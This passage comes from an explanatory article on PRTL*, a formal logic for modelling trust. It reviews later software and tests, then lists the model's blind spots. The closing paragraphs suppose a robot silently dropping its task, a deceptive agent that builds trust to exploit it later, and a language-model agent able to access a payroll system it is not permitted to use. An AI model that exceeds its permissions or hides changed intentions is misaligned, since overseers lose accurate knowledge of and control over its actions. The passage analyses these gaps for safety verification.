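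The model assumes that agents remember everything they have observed. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting old memories fade would be more realistic, and that the general problem would become decidable if agents forgot in a suitable way.

### Later software and tests

Huang and colleagues left a model checker for future work. *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, an Oxford doctoral thesis deposited in 2022, describes working software for a different model, in which agents usually choose the option they expect to be best but sometimes choose a worse one, as people do. According to the thesis, in an experiment where people played the trust game against a computer program, the software predicted their behaviour as well as the best existing methods, and better in some circumstances. This is evidence for modelling beliefs and motives together,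 but the experiment didn't test PRTL* or its two trust operators.

The documentation for *webppl cognitive agents*, a software library built on the same kind of game, shows how this approach replaces a fixed threshold. A player can value "mental rewards", such as being trusted or avoiding guilt, alongside money. To take an invented case, suppose keeping the money gives Bob 1 unit of money and no trust from Alice, and sharing gives him half a unit of money and 1 unit of trust. If he puts weight w on trust and 1 − w on money, sharing is better when

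0.5(1 − w) + w > 1 − w

which holds when w is above 1/3. The library can also work backwards from people's choices to estimate such weights. In PRTL*, by contrast, the designer has to supply Bob's threshold of 0.7, and nothing in the model explains why it isn't 0.5.

*Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (2023) uses existing software for proving theorems and checking models, and distinguishes strategic, epistemic and commitment trust. Ahmad and co-authors tested a simpler mathematical model with people who played a cooperative trust game with a robot over four sessions. The model combines a person's general readiness to trust with the situation and what the person has learned, and its scores were related to the trust participants reported. There seems to be no comparable test of whether people's trust follows the competence and disposition operators.

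### What the model leaves out

PRTL* covers only part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. Huang and colleagues deliberately omit the fulfilment belief. The logic has no separate operators for persistence or self-confidence, although a designer could describe both as hidden features of an agent. Their version of the trust game records only facts such as which player is richer, not the payoffs as numbers, so anyone who wants to derive a threshold from the stakes must do so separately.

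The model can attribute a failure only to causes that the designer has listed. If smoke and bad tracks are both on the list, a failed survey will raise Ana's belief in whichever explains it better. If the robot failed because of an unlisted software fault, no evidence will lead her to suspect it. Similarly, Alice can never discover that Bob is a third, unlisted type, who shares small sums to win her trust and plans to keep a large one.

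The model also assumes that agents notice when someone else changes their mind, though they can't see the new goal or intention. This is harmless in the trust game because Bob has to form an intention before he acts. But a robot's control software could drop Ana's survey for another job without any outward sign, and a model that assumes she would notice will overstate what she knows.

Competence trust also equates what an agent can do with what it is permitted to do. Ana's language-model agent could log in to the payroll system but wasn't permitted to. If the designer leaves that action out because it is forbidden, the agent won't be able to take it in the model, and Ana's trust that it will stay out of the system will be too high. To use the model for safety, the designer has to include every action the agent could take and represent its permissions separately.
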